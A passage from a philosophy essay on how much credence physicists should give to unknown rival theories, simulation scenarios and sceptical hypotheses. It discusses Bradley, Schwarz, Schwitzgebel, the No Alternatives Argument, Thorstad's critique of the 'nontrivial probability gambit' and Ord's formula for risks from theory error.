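If the catch-all probably contains a rival as plausible as T, it must be at least about as probable as T, so T's probability can't be much more than one half. Ruhmkorff doubts that history shows such rivals exist, but accepts that we may also lack evidence that they don't. That evidence might come from centuries in which physics stayed stable although people tried hard to replace it. Physicists today can start gathering it, but they won't live to see the outcome. Meanwhile, Ruhmkorff thinks they may reasonably be either optimistic or pessimistic.

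The limit of one half applies only to the probability that a theory is true in every respect. If the rivals all agree with the Core Theory about chemistry, a physicist can give half her credence to the Core Theory and half to them and still be almost certain how a chemical reaction will turn out.

### Where a prior for mimics could come from

No experiment can determine the probability of 0.001 that the physicist gave to mimics. Simplicity is the traditional reason for keeping it small, and Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, examines how strongly simplicity supports doing so. A world might contain no simulations, or one, or a simulation inside a simulation, and so on without limit. The probabilities of these levels must add up to 1, so they can't all be equal, and the least arbitrary rule is to give each extra level less than the one before.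 A world without simulations is then more probable than any other single level, but it may be less probable than all the others combined. The first level gets 50 per cent if each level has half the probability of the one before, but only 1 per cent if each has 99 per cent of it.

Bradley also counts the ways each level could turn out. A single universe either obeys Newton's laws or doesn't, which makes two possibilities. If it contains another universe, which also either obeys them or doesn't, there are four. If the two levels are equally probable, each of the two possibilities gets a quarter and each of the four gets an eighth. Each specific possibility with a simulation is therefore less probable than each one without, but the simulation possibilities still add up to one half. Bradley concludes that simplicity gives the ordinary view of the world real but modest support.

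Schwarz's *Are we living in a computer simulation?* starts from a much lower prior. We give almost no credence to the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, although it fits all our evidence. Schwarz thinks we should treat an extra layer of reality the same way, as we would the idea that a café is full of undetectable angels. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes we are simulated, but says we shouldn't argue with sceptics on their own terms.

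Schwarz adds that our experience is evidence against a simulation, because most programs that could generate a person's experiences would make them poorer, more fragmented and more chaotic than ours. He rejects the objection that simulators would want their worlds to be coherent. He argues that we have no right to assume anything about simulators' aims before we look at the evidence, or even to assume that simulators exist, since random fluctuations of matter might have produced the computer.

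This argument isn't evidence against a perfect simulation once we have specified it, but it can help explain why the prior for one should be small. Suppose someone gives all simulations together a probability of 10 per cent, and thinks that one in a hundred would be as coherent as our world. Then the coherent ones started with a probability of only 0.001, the figure in the table, and our experience has ruled out the rest. But most *unsimulated* worlds one could imagine would be chaotic too, so Schwarz needs a reason to think that coherence is rarer among simulations. His reason depends on counting possible programs. Bostrom counts people instead, and expects most simulated people to live in worlds that somebody designed to resemble history.

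Schwarz rejects that way of counting because it would also require us to take seriously the idea that we are Boltzmann brains. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (2024). They argue that even if our evidence supports the existence of vast numbers of Boltzmann brains just like us, it doesn't support the claim that we are among them.

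Schwitzgebel (2014), in *1% Skepticism*, is less willing to dismiss such scenarios. He gives about 0.1 per cent each to dreaming, to living in a small or unstable simulation, and to cosmological accidents such as being a Boltzmann brain. He adds a little for "wildcard" scenarios he has overlooked, as a catch-all for other ways his everyday beliefs could be wrong. His total is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, give or take a factor of ten.

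Schwitzgebel gets these numbers by ruling out extremes. A 90 per cent credence that he is awake seems too low, since he is surer of it than he is that four coin tosses won't all come up heads. But 99.999 per cent seems too high, because he wouldn't bet his retirement savings on it to win a dollar. He also notes that experts disagree about what dreams are like. If there is a 20 per cent chance that he is wrong about dreams in general, and a 20 per cent chance that, if so, he often dreams of ordinary days at the office, there is a 4 per cent chance that such dreams are common. Given that, he can't see a respectable way to get the chance that he is dreaming now down to one in 100,000.

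Schwitzgebel responds to the objection that these doubts refute themselves, since a person who may be dreaming can't trust what she remembers about dreams. He compares her to someone who sees the outside world only through video feeds and learns from one of them that the feeds are unreliable. That person shouldn't ignore the warning and go back to trusting the feeds. He accepts that a *high* credence in one particular sceptical scenario is probably unstable, but holds that a low credence spread over many scenarios isn't.

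That seems right, but his 1 per cent isn't a prior for mimics. He agrees with Chalmers that a large, stable simulation would leave ordinary beliefs true, so he doesn't count it as a sceptical scenario. The scenarios he does count would often become apparent, for example when the dreamer wakes up.

### Whether a failed search for rivals is evidence

Physicists have searched for alternatives to their best theories for decades. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, show how failing to find any can support a theory even without new experiments. They developed the argument for theories that experiments can't yet test, such as string theory, but it also bears on the unidentified rivals included in the catch-all.

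1. Scientists are more likely to fail to find an alternative if few alternatives exist.
2. The fewer alternatives exist, the more likely it is that the theory scientists already have is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
3. So a failed search makes it more probable that the theory is empirically adequate.

Dawid and colleagues prove the conclusion from these premises and a few other mild assumptions. The conclusion holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain.

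Failing to find an alternative to a theory supports it less when alternatives are harder to find. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many, and that it has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate if there are none and a 20 per cent chance if there are many. Its overall chance is 55 per cent. If scientists would find an existing alternative half the time, finding none raises the theory's chance to 67 per cent. If the problem is so hard that they would fail 95 per cent of the time even when alternatives exist, finding none raises it only to 56 per cent.

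Dawid and colleagues recognise this problem. A failed search for alternatives also supports the idea that the question is too hard for present-day science, and may support it more strongly than it supports the theory. Menon (2018) therefore argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the proof can't guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors needed for significant support are plausible in a field with a record of success. If earlier theories in the field made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and the same may be true of the latest theory. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that a theory's likelihood of having undiscovered rivals depends heavily on social and historical facts, such as the structure of scientific communities.

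For the Core Theory, the argument is therefore strong within quantum field theory, which physicists have searched thoroughly, and weak outside it, where nobody knows how hard alternatives are to find. The argument also doesn't apply to mimics, because Dawid and colleagues count two theories with the same predictions as one. They note that otherwise anyone could invent infinitely many alternatives.

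### Probabilities without new evidence

A reader might suspect that people simply make up figures like 0.001 for mimics or 1 per cent for scepticism. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, raises this complaint in a debate about ethics. Some people who think the far future should be a moral priority defend bold claims about it by saying that each deserves at least a 1 per cent chance, and that this is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad objects that they offer no new evidence for the 1 per cent. Anyone could defend a silly hypothesis the same way, such as that our descendants will all be held captive and made to hear Christmas carols for ever. Thorstad would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most bold claims must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another and the total can't exceed 1.

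Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in a comment that the 1 per cent was only an illustration. He argued that showing that the case for a claim is inconclusive doesn't show that the claim's probability is negligible. He also thinks the claim he was defending is far more credible than the one about carols.

In physics, Thorstad's objection works well against particular hypotheses but not against the catch-all. If a million unspecified rivals to the Core Theory share a probability of 10 per cent, each has on average one chance in ten million. A physicist can therefore dismiss each one and still take the total seriously. The catch-all also has some evidence behind it, since scientists have replaced successful theories with ones their predecessors hadn't thought of.

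No experiment has ever revealed that an exact mimic of an accepted theory was true, and none could. Anyone who gives mimics a substantial probability must therefore rely on something like Bostrom's counting of observers. Kipping's figure of nearly one half depends mostly on the prior he chose. Schwitzgebel partly anticipates Thorstad by requiring some positive reason for each doubt. We know that people dream, but nothing suggests that aliens put Schwitzgebel's brain in a vat last night, so he gives that possibility less than one chance in a million.

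### What the credence changes

Suppose physicists calculate that an event has probability p. Let c be the credence that physics is badly wrong about events of this kind, and q the event's probability if it is. Ord and colleagues' formula then becomes

P = (1 − c)p + cq

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, P can't differ from p by more than c. If c is 1 per cent, a calculated probability of 50 per cent stays between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, which hardly matters. But a calculated probability of 10⁻³⁰ could in principle rise to 1 per cent. In the same way, an event that physicists consider practically certain becomes slightly less certain.

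For familiar events, past experience also limits q. Under known physics, a glass of water at room temperature has less than one chance in 10 to the power of 10²³ of suddenly freezing. Physics isn't reliable enough to justify a figure that small, but people have watched at least a trillion glasses of water, and as far as anyone knows none has done this. When something hasn't happened in n trials, statisticians usually take its chance to be below about 3/n. So even if physics is wrong about water, q is probably below 3 × 10⁻¹², and with c at 1 per cent the extra chance is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. That limit is vastly higher than the calculated figure but still far too small to worry about. This reasoning assumes that the next glass will behave like earlier ones, which a simulator could prevent. Collider disasters are harder to judge because nobody on the planet would survive one to record it.

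Leaving some probability for an unidentified error doesn't help us work out which unlikely event to expect. Some critics told Ord and colleagues that their argument implied we shouldn't even drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord's team replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

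A specific doubt can change what it makes sense to do. While writing about dreams, Schwitzgebel once jumped into the air on an empty campus path, in case he was dreaming and could fly. He estimated the chance that he was dreaming at about 0.3 per cent, and thought the pleasure of flying would be a thousand times as great as the downside of a failed jump. The jump was worth it on those numbers, because he had a reason to connect dreaming with flying. He had no such reason to fear a god who punishes people for trying to fly, since a god who rewards them is about as likely.

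If the inventor of a perpetual motion machine argues that physicists might be wrong about energy, she needs evidence about the machine itself before that possibility counts in its favour. She is right that they might be wrong, but their error could equally mean that the machine will stop sooner than they predict.
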